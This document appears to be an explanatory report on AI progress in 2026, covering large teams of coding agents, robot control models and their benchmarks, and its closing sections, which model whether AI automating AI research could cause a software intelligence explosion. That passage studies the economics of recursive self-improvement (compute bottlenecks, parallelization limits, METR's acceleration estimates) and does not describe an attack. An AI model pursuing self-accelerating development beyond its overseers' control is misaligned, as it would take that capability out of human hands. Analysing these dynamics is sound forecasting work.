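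The agents had advantages besides their number. OpenAI used a new model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further-trained version during the project. The agents also started from a related result about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

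Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, credits less than 10% of the result to the team of agents and most of the rest to the model. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive. His judgement is informed, but without a smaller run, nobody knows how many agents the problem needed.

Even if a single agent could have found the proof eventually, it might have taken too long to be practical. Writing 130 billion tokens at 35 a second takes almost 120 years. One agent might have needed far fewer tokens, since the groups tried many approaches that failed, but even a hundredth as many would have taken more than a year. Epoch AI expects developers to rely more on teams because working in parallel saves more time as tasks get longer.

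The number of agents that can run at once can therefore limit what AI achieves on the hardest problems that can be divided among them. A laboratory with a tenth of the hardware might have had to give up. Whatever its hardware, a laboratory would also have needed a model good enough to make any progress.

Anthropic's operating system project is harder to interpret. An engineer gave Claude Fable 5.2 a simple prompt and an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days. They built a prototype that started up on an ordinary laptop and had its own kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), drivers, file storage, installer and graphical interface. The project shows that a team this large can produce working software with many connected parts, which Anthropic's teams of 80 on older models had largely failed to do. But it doesn't show how long 100 agents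 would have taken or how reliable the system would be in daily use.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

More agents help if they can work on separate parts without constantly consulting one another. Sometimes an operator can arrange this by changing how the agents test their work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

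At first, the 16 agents building a new compiler could each work on a different failed test. But compiling Linux was one huge test, so they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. According to the developer site AI Engineer, the team then used an established compiler for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for only a few at a time. This let different agents find different bugs, so the extra agents were useful again.

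The agents also need a quick way to check that each part is right and that the parts work together. Lean can check both for a proof. A computer can test whether an operating system starts, but not whether a game is enjoyable, which is partly why Anthropic's 80 agents could complete most of their changes and still build a bad game. Wilson Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a similar result at the software company Cursor, where a large team of agents built a web browser from scratch that worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished.

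Using more agents helps only when the task is large enough that dividing it saves more effort than coordination takes. Looking up a recipe in Minecraft takes one step, so handing it to another agent takes more effort than it saves. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, many businesses use several agents where one would do, including companies that spent months designing teams before discovering that they only needed better instructions for a single agent. A single agent also works better when a decision, such as choosing between job candidates, depends on weighing all the facts together and those facts fit into its context.

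Even when adding agents helps, the skill of each agent can matter more. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, 45 agents on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, more than six times the 41 found by 45 agents on Opus 4.8, though the two teams may not have used the same number of tokens. At the upper end of Ord's estimate, a team would have to be about 15 times as large to work six and a half times as fast.

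## How far AI can act in the physical world

The largest agent teams of 2026 wrote proofs and programs, which a computer can store and check. Physical work is harder to delegate to AI. Robots can navigate many kinds of places, and they handle objects well in warehouses arranged for them. The best robots finish a chore a little more than half the time in homes they have never entered. Physical work also slows AI systems that have no robots, because someone has to run the experiments they propose.

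### How a robot model turns images into movements

The first language models in robotics only planned. In 2022, Google's SayCan broke a request into small steps, so cleaning up a spill began with fetching a rag (Understanding Robots, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Other software had to turn each step into movement, which was the harder part.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot using camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf". Google made the first one, RT-2, by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. For each image, the model outputs a series of numbers that give the position and rotation of the gripper at the end of the robot's arm. The motors move the arm there, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

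The cycle has to be fast, because a slipping glass will hit the floor within a second. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights, ran on four AI chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second. Later models are smaller and produce movements in chunks. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion weights and takes 73 milliseconds to compute the next second of movement.

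Humanoid robots need even quicker corrections because they can fall over. *Helix*, from the humanoid maker Figure, describes a system that divides the work between two networks. A slow one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one sends movement commands to the joints 200 times a second. A later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, also uses touch and joint positions, and controls the legs as well as the arms. It unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help.

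### Why text isn't enough

To teach a robot a chore, a person usually guides it through the chore hundreds of times by remote control while the robot records its camera images and movements. A model then learns which movements go with which images.

Text contains little information about how to move the body during physical tasks. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions online for moving your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. Everyone already knows how, and nobody could put it into words anyway. Even expert instructions for playing the violin are only a starting point for someone who has never held one.

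Physical Intelligence measured how much robot data matters, using everyday tasks that Benjie Holson had proposed as a "Robot Olympics", such as spreading peanut butter, turning a key in a lock and turning a sock inside out. It collected under nine hours of demonstrations for most of the tasks. A model already trained on many other robot tasks succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and got 72% of the way through a task on average. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned for the same tasks never succeeded, and got 9% of the way through on average.

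Robot data is scarce because people have to produce it in real time. Researchers gathered more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations for *RDT2* with a hand-held device. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese company X Square Robot trained on over a million recorded movements from more than 20 types of robot.

Figure relies on people filming themselves to train its robots. Леви reports in *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* that more than 86,000 people a week film everyday actions with a phone app and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four, and at that rate Figure's dataset grows by as much in less than eight hours. But a video of someone wringing out a sponge doesn't record how hard they squeezed, and the robot's hands aren't the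 same as theirs.

### General models that control robots directly

GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can choose gripper positions by itself. Two months earlier, no general model was good at this. In Anthropic's tests on a well-known set of robot-arm tasks, the best general model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for a specialised robot model. In a test by the evaluator Robocurve, Astra succeeded in placing a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5.

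Astra also did well in RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark from Nvidia. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time without fine-tuning on robot data, while the best specialised model on the leaderboard reached 51.0%. Each success took about 31 million tokens and cost about $36. A simpler set-up succeeded 66.3% of the time and cost about $2 per success, but Astra needed almost 19 seconds for each decision, while the specialised models that Nvidia ran for comparison needed milliseconds.

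These results narrow the claim that robots need data that text doesn't supply. A general model can work out where a gripper should go, but it is still poor at moving quickly and precisely. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found this split within one benchmark, RoboDojo. Astra excelled at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with those that need precision. Its top average score therefore depended on the benchmark's mix of tasks. *VICTR* (2026), which tested Astra on two real arms, likewise found that it planned well but carried out movements less well than specialised models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) concluded that robots still need fast, precise control from models trained for it.

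Some of the slowness comes from the software around the model. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With controls that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and typically took 4 minutes. The average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13.

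A general model can also supervise a specialised one. Anthropic found that such pairs still do slightly worse than the specialised model alone on tasks that model can already do. The strongest supervisors help on tasks the specialised model can't do by itself.

Giving a model a realistic body makes its job much harder. In *Robots' Last Exam*, a simulated test from November 2026, models had to finish 16 complete jobs based on real occupations, in settings such as cafés, shops and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them when it could steer free-floating grippers and a movable camera. None of the nine models tested finished a job when they had to use a simulated two-armed robot with the usual limits on how its arms can move. Short tasks with a prepared starting position went much better, and Fable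 5.2 completed 46 of 80. In long jobs, as in long computer tasks, an early mistake can make all the later steps fail.

In another simulated test that month, Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for steering it through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 trials with a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack.

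OpenAI is betting on general models for robotics. It has closed its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. But Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expects robots to need small specialised models that run on board and work without a network connection.

### Why robots don't multiply as software does

Even with a perfect model for controlling robots, physical work wouldn't grow as fast as digital work. One rack of current chips can run thousands of coding agents at once, but folding two towels at once takes two robots, and someone has to build, deliver, charge and repair each one. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) puts the price of humanoids at $13,500 to $130,000 and reports that the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery.

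The number of industrial robots is growing far more slowly than the capacity to run AI agents. There were five million industrial robots in the world in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Humanoids are a small part of the robot total, and their number may grow much faster. Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026) mentions Chinese factories that assemble one every ten minutes. A factory working at that rate day and night would build about 53,000 a year, roughly the number of agents that a dozen racks can run.

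Robots of the same design can share skills by loading the same weights, but skills transfer less easily between designs. Fung (2026), in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, gives the example of a specialist laundry robot with rigid arms, overhead cameras and grippers made for fabric. A humanoid can use what that robot has learned about where a shirt's shoulders are, but it can't repeat the same movements because, unlike a fixed arm, it has to shift its hips and feet to stay upright as it reaches across the table.

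### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, rated robots on 14 concrete tasks. They counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they repeat fixed routines.

| Stage | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse | Inspecting things underwater |
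| Pilot use | None | Delivering food; taking a person through a building |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |

Customers were already using robots for all three kinds of navigation, but for only one of the 11 handling tasks. Much of the difference is that handling requires more precision. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but a gripper that far off will miss a glass. The one handling task in use, warehouse picking, is simple and happens in a place that people can design around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks and stows items from books to bags of sweets at close to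 human speed, in an area that people don't enter.

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Long hours make up for only part of the difference, since such a robot would do in 20 hours what a person does in two to seven. Slowness matters less at home, where few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon while they are out.

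The main obstacle was transfer, the ability to do a task in a new place or with new objects. For instance, Physical Intelligence's robot could open a lock with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on that particular lock.

Results since then have been impressive where people can arrange the surroundings. In the February review, the best package sorter was a humanoid that took about four times as long as an average worker. In August, X Square Robot (2026) had a system of robots sort 10,000 parcels in 5 hours and 14 minutes, or one every 1.88 seconds. The robots shared the work, so each may have spent longer than that on a parcel.

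In a slower pilot at BMW in 2025, a Figure robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one part every 50 seconds. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's wireless network.

### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar tasks

Two companies directly tested whether robots' training transfers to new situations in the autumn of 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoid robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. The robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, but they had never been in these homes, and their training hadn't included the toys, towels or bedding in the test.

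Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) sets out what counted as success:

- To tidy the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, in at most a minute per toy.
- A towel had to end up with its four corners within an inch of one another, in at most three minutes.
- To make the bed, the robot had to pull the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the cover smooth, in at most a minute for each pillow and each side.

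Trials received no partial credit and failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure trained a second model on the same chores but without the videos of people, and it succeeded in only 9% of trials (8.3% according to Леви). The two models had the same design and tests, so the difference is almost certainly due to the videos.

The strict scoring doesn't show how well the robots handled single objects. If collecting 14 toys takes 14 independent steps, a 56% chance of getting all of them means a 96% chance of getting each one, while a 9% chance of getting all of them means an 84% chance for each toy. This is only an illustration, because the 56% is an average over all three chores, but it shows why a robot can look competent for several minutes and still leave the job unfinished. With 420 trials, chance alone could have moved the result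 by about five percentage points in either direction, and perhaps more, because trials in the same home have a lot in common.

In a November test by X Square, the company's model WALL-OSS-1.0 completed 55.1% of 312 new tasks with real robots, including some that needed tools or two arms. According to Exame, the model had received no demonstrations of these tasks and no extra training for them.

Both companies ended up at about 55% by coincidence. Figure's robots did familiar chores in unfamiliar places, while X Square's model had to do tasks that nobody had prepared it for. Neither result measures the chance that a robot will do whatever its owner asks. The February review found that most companies hadn't demonstrated transfer at all, so both results are still well above what it would have suggested. But a robot that leaves nearly half its chores unfinished needs a person nearby.

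Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that the best robot demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most. Rebuilding an engine or fitting kitchen cabinets takes hours, and the worker has to keep track of what is already done.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are hard for AI and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation, similar to Rodney Brooks's, was that perception and movement had evolved over about a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000.

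In November 2026, AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, while nine leading models failed to get any laundry into a simulated washing machine. These results seem to fit the view that current AI is more limited in physical tasks than in mathematics.

Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox, and that it is appealing because of the examples people choose. Suppose there were 100 tasks, divided equally into four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people would not help predict its difficulty for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe. They also seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, because they make so little progress on them.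 Without these two groups, the remaining 50 tasks fit the paradox perfectly, since each is easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation for the paradox. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked only in closed settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or science takes common sense, which supporters of the paradox themselves say is hard for AI. Narayanan adds that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots. People also cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until neural networks made rapid progress around 2012.

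The criticism shows that the paradox doesn't hold as a general rule. Robots can already do some things that people find easy, such as finding their way across a building, which they do for paying customers. AI also still struggles with some things that people find hard, such as judging which research is worth doing. The paradox is also a poor guide to when robots will gain new abilities. Holson had chosen his Robot Olympics tasks to require abilities that robots lacked, yet Physical Intelligence managed most of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the robots learned both from camera images alone.

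People are bad at noticing how difficult their own manual skills are, so a humanoid that runs 100 metres in under nine seconds looks more impressive than one that folds a T-shirt. Folding can be harder for a robot because the shirt changes shape every time the robot touches it, while a running track is flat and doesn't change.

Physical Intelligence attributes robots' lag to a shortage of training data, which is a better explanation than evolution. AI has difficulty learning skills from little data, and the internet is full of text but contains few records of how hands move. Figure's experiment supports this explanation, since videos of people raised the success rate about sixfold. If scarce data is the cause, the gap between AI's reasoning and its handling of objects should shrink as companies collect more. An explanation based on a billion years of evolution gives no reason to expect this.

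### Where AI without a robot has to wait

An AI system that proposes experiments doesn't need a body if a laboratory runs them, but it has to wait for the results. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

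This fits the idea that AI speeds up thinking more than testing, though the answers are the scientists' own impressions. A longer list of ideas can still be useful if it lets them pick better ones to test. Some of the 25% may have spent the hours they saved on experiments, or may work in fields where a computer can do the testing.

Drug trials involve some of the longest waits. Also in September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug the company found using AI and intended to treat scarring of the lungs. Phase 3 is usually the last stage of testing before approval, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Running more copies of an AI can do little to shorten this wait, because doctors have to observe how the patients' lungs change, but better drug candidates would mean fewer years spent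 on failures.

AI can run physical experiments itself if each trial is short and a machine can set it up again. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes an automated robotics laboratory directed by coding agents. The agents wrote control code, tried it on real robot arms, studied the camera footage to see what had gone wrong, and revised the code. Other software reset the scene, ran safety checks and judged each result. In this way, the robots learned to sort tiny pins, cut zip ties and push graphics cards into their slots.

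The robots reached a 99% success rate on high-precision tasks, but with up to eight attempts at each step. If the attempts were independent, a 44% chance of success per attempt would be enough to reach 99%, since 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. But each retry made use of the previous failure, so the success rate on the first attempt could have been higher or lower than 44%. The first-attempt rate matters in a factory, where a failed attempt may break the part.

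One agent took almost five hours to master a task, while eight working in parallel took about two, a speed-up of about 2.5. This is slightly less than Ord's estimates for teams of software agents would suggest. In this laboratory, the AI sometimes delayed the robots, which stood idle while the models were debugging or waiting for inference.

### Human hands and simulations as substitutes

AI can also act through people. Gary Peltz, for example, tested Co-Scientist's drug suggestions on liver cells. This works well if the person already has the skill, because the AI then has to provide only the plan. But written instructions can't supply a skill that the person lacks. Each person can also do only one job at a time, so the number of skilled people limits this kind of work much as the number of robots limits work done by robots.

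People can do physical tasks remotely by controlling robots. The company 1X sells a home robot, NEO, for $20,000, and owners can book an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. As with coding agents, the labour a robot saves depends on how much of a person's time it takes. A robot doesn't save any labour if it needs an operator all the time, as Tesla's robots apparently did when they served drinks at an event in 2024.

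A simulated robot costs almost nothing to copy and never breaks. Simulation works well for balance and walking. Figure trained one layer of Helix 02's control system entirely in simulation and then used it on real robots. But a simulation can't prepare a robot for things its designers didn't think of. Fauna Robotics' robot could walk on almost any surface until one thick, high-friction carpet tripped it up. In Fetch Robotics' simulation, warehouse workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and the company's algorithm performed much worse.

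Good results in simulation can also be misleading. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulated scenes may have memorised them. Rebuilding a real scene in enough detail to avoid this can take more than an hour. Results also depend heavily on how realistic the tasks are. According to Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, Stanford University's latest AI Index reports that the best systems succeed almost 90% of the time on one simulated benchmark, but only 12.4% on a more realistic set of 1,000 household tasks.

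Insilico has to give rentosertib to patients and wait for the results because nobody knows enough about human lungs to simulate what a new drug will do to them over several years. Programmers can simulate a falling box because they know the laws that govern how it falls.

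## What each limit implies for the growth of AI capability

Researchers can test most ideas about AI software on a computer, so an AI system that does AI research doesn't have to wait for a patient's lungs to change or for a robot to finish a chore. If its research succeeds, it produces a better AI researcher, and progress could keep getting faster without new hardware.

Each additional copy of an AI system speeds up this loop less than the one before. A shortage of computing power for experiments could cap the speed-up at twofold or at a thousandfold, and nobody has good enough data to tell which. The lack of a body hardly affects research on software, but it slows the building of chips, power plants and factories.

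### How AI could speed up its own development

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that a software intelligence explosion could happen once AI has taken over AI research. This is a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with no new hardware or additional human researchers. AI copies do research that makes AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more copies, or more capable ones, which do more research.

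Ideas get harder to find, and the loop has to overcome this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that a developer can make only once.

Suppose AI does all the research and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run twice as many copies of the AI. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months. The one after that takes less than seven, and at this rate even an endless series of doublings would fit into four years. In practice, software efficiency would reach some limit first. But if each doubling needs 2.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 15 months, the third takes almost 19, and progress slows.

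Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

The loop can also run while people still do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates the loop's present strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In their data, doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points, and developers have had to double their research effort with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points double research productivity, which means an increase of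 roughly 15% per point.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), so the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

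More recent figures are higher. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That is double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. If the internal model scores less than about five points above Mythos 5, the increase would pass the 15%-per-point mark, since 1.15⁵ ≈ 2. But the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

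### More copies or faster ones

Economists usually assume that research speeds up with the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is below one:

rate of progress = (number of researchers)^λ

Ord's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents is an exponent of this kind. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many copies make progress only ten times as fast. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why research has this problem and ordinary production doesn't. A second factory making the same goods adds to the supply, but a second team writing the same paper adds almost nothing.

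Making each copy faster avoids the duplication, because a fast copy can use the result of one step in the next. If thinking is the only thing that takes time, copies that run 100 times as fast make progress 100 times as fast.

In Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode, an agent writes up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. At that top speed it costs five times as much per hour, so a fixed budget pays for a fifth as many agents. If progress scales with the number of agents to the power λ, the smaller, faster team progresses 2.5 × (1/5)^0.5 ≈ 1.1 times as fast as the larger one when λ = 0.5, but only 0.8 times as fast when λ = 0.7. At these prices, speed is worth buying only when extra copies duplicate a lot of one another's work.

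Fast copies of an AI system still have to wait for experiments. Training a model takes many steps, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips allow more training runs at once, but Trammell points out that shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

He also thinks the standard formula overestimates progress when the number of researchers is very large, because with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in any amount of time. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would need several rounds of changes and tests. Only so many researchers can usefully work together at any given time, and raising that limit takes better ways of dividing and combining their work, such as Anthropic's tools for agent teams.

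Whether an explosion happens depends partly on how quickly this limit rises. If it rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI copies are easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records. But they are also too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, but that the usual evidence can't show when.

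### Computing power for experiments

AI research also needs hardware to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of released models. If AI supplies unlimited thinking but the hardware for experiments stays the same, progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

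Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that K is the amount of computing power for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, by people or AI, and Y is the rate of progress. If both inputs have equal weight, the usual formula is

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

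Y = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

When K = 1 and L = 1, Y = 1. Doubling the number of researchers raises Y to 1.33, and multiplying it by a hundred raises Y to 1.98. Y never exceeds 2, however many researchers are added, because the term 0.5/K stays at 0.5. This upper limit is very sensitive to σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Progress with 100 times the researchers | With a million times | With unlimited researchers |
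|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A developer that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying much more computing per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

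Two models estimated from 27 yearly observations gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, σ is 2.58, so a 1% fall in the relative price of computing goes with about 2.6% more computing per researcher. Computing and researchers would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent an explosion. The other model gives −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

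The two models measure experiments differently. The baseline uses raw computing power, which got cheaper. The other counts experiments close in size to the developer's largest AI models, which grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. In both cases, developers spent a growing share of their money on computing. Under the baseline, it looks as though they were substituting cheaper computing for labor, while under the other model, it looks as though they kept paying for more expensive experiments because they couldn't do without them.

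The data are too limited to show which count is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each developer used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the developer used for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The baseline estimate is also uncertain, since its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of computing in another way.

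Tom Davidson answers an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Critics had taken σ from studies of other industries, such as American manufacturing, where it is about 0.7. That value would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. Davidson replies that these studies usually cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the typical one.

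Davidson's most important argument is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability needs half as much computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with it, so K doesn't stay fixed. Critics can answer that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, but progress in algorithms didn't slow down.

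That is good evidence that σ isn't close to zero, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research that found many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large models. If so, AI researchers could have thousands of good ideas and still need more hardware to benefit from them.

Davidson thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. The table shows that differences within that range matter little at first but enormously later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective computing power 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck.

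### Whether copies or skill would run short

In these models, enough weak researchers equal one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that are complements. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research on those tasks a given amount of hardware produces.

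An explosion in AI capability requires rapid growth in both the range of tasks AI can do and the number of copies that can run. If AI could do half of research tasks, even unlimited copies would speed up research only about sixfold by his formula, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90%, the ceiling would be about 370-fold, since all the human researchers could move to the remaining tenth. But reaching that ceiling would require a vast number of copies. If AI learned to do more tasks but the hardware couldn't run more copies, each task would get fewer copies.

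Tadepalli estimated how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. For capability, he estimated how many times the ceiling doubles, meaning the most research that would be possible with unlimited copies. Both numbers have to be above 1 for an explosion.

| Factor | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (ceiling on research with unlimited copies) | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
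| Efficiency (research per unit of hardware) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the lower number in 80% of them. At a value of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would take at most about 4% less time than the one before, so the acceleration would be barely noticeable at first.

This supports the view that running capacity matters most, at least for the growth of AI. In this model, skill is improving fast enough, but the number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can support may not be growing fast enough. However, existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the hardware needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of it could stop the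 loop even if both numbers are above 1.

### What slows research at AI companies

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis before publication, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

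The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The figure was only 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models.

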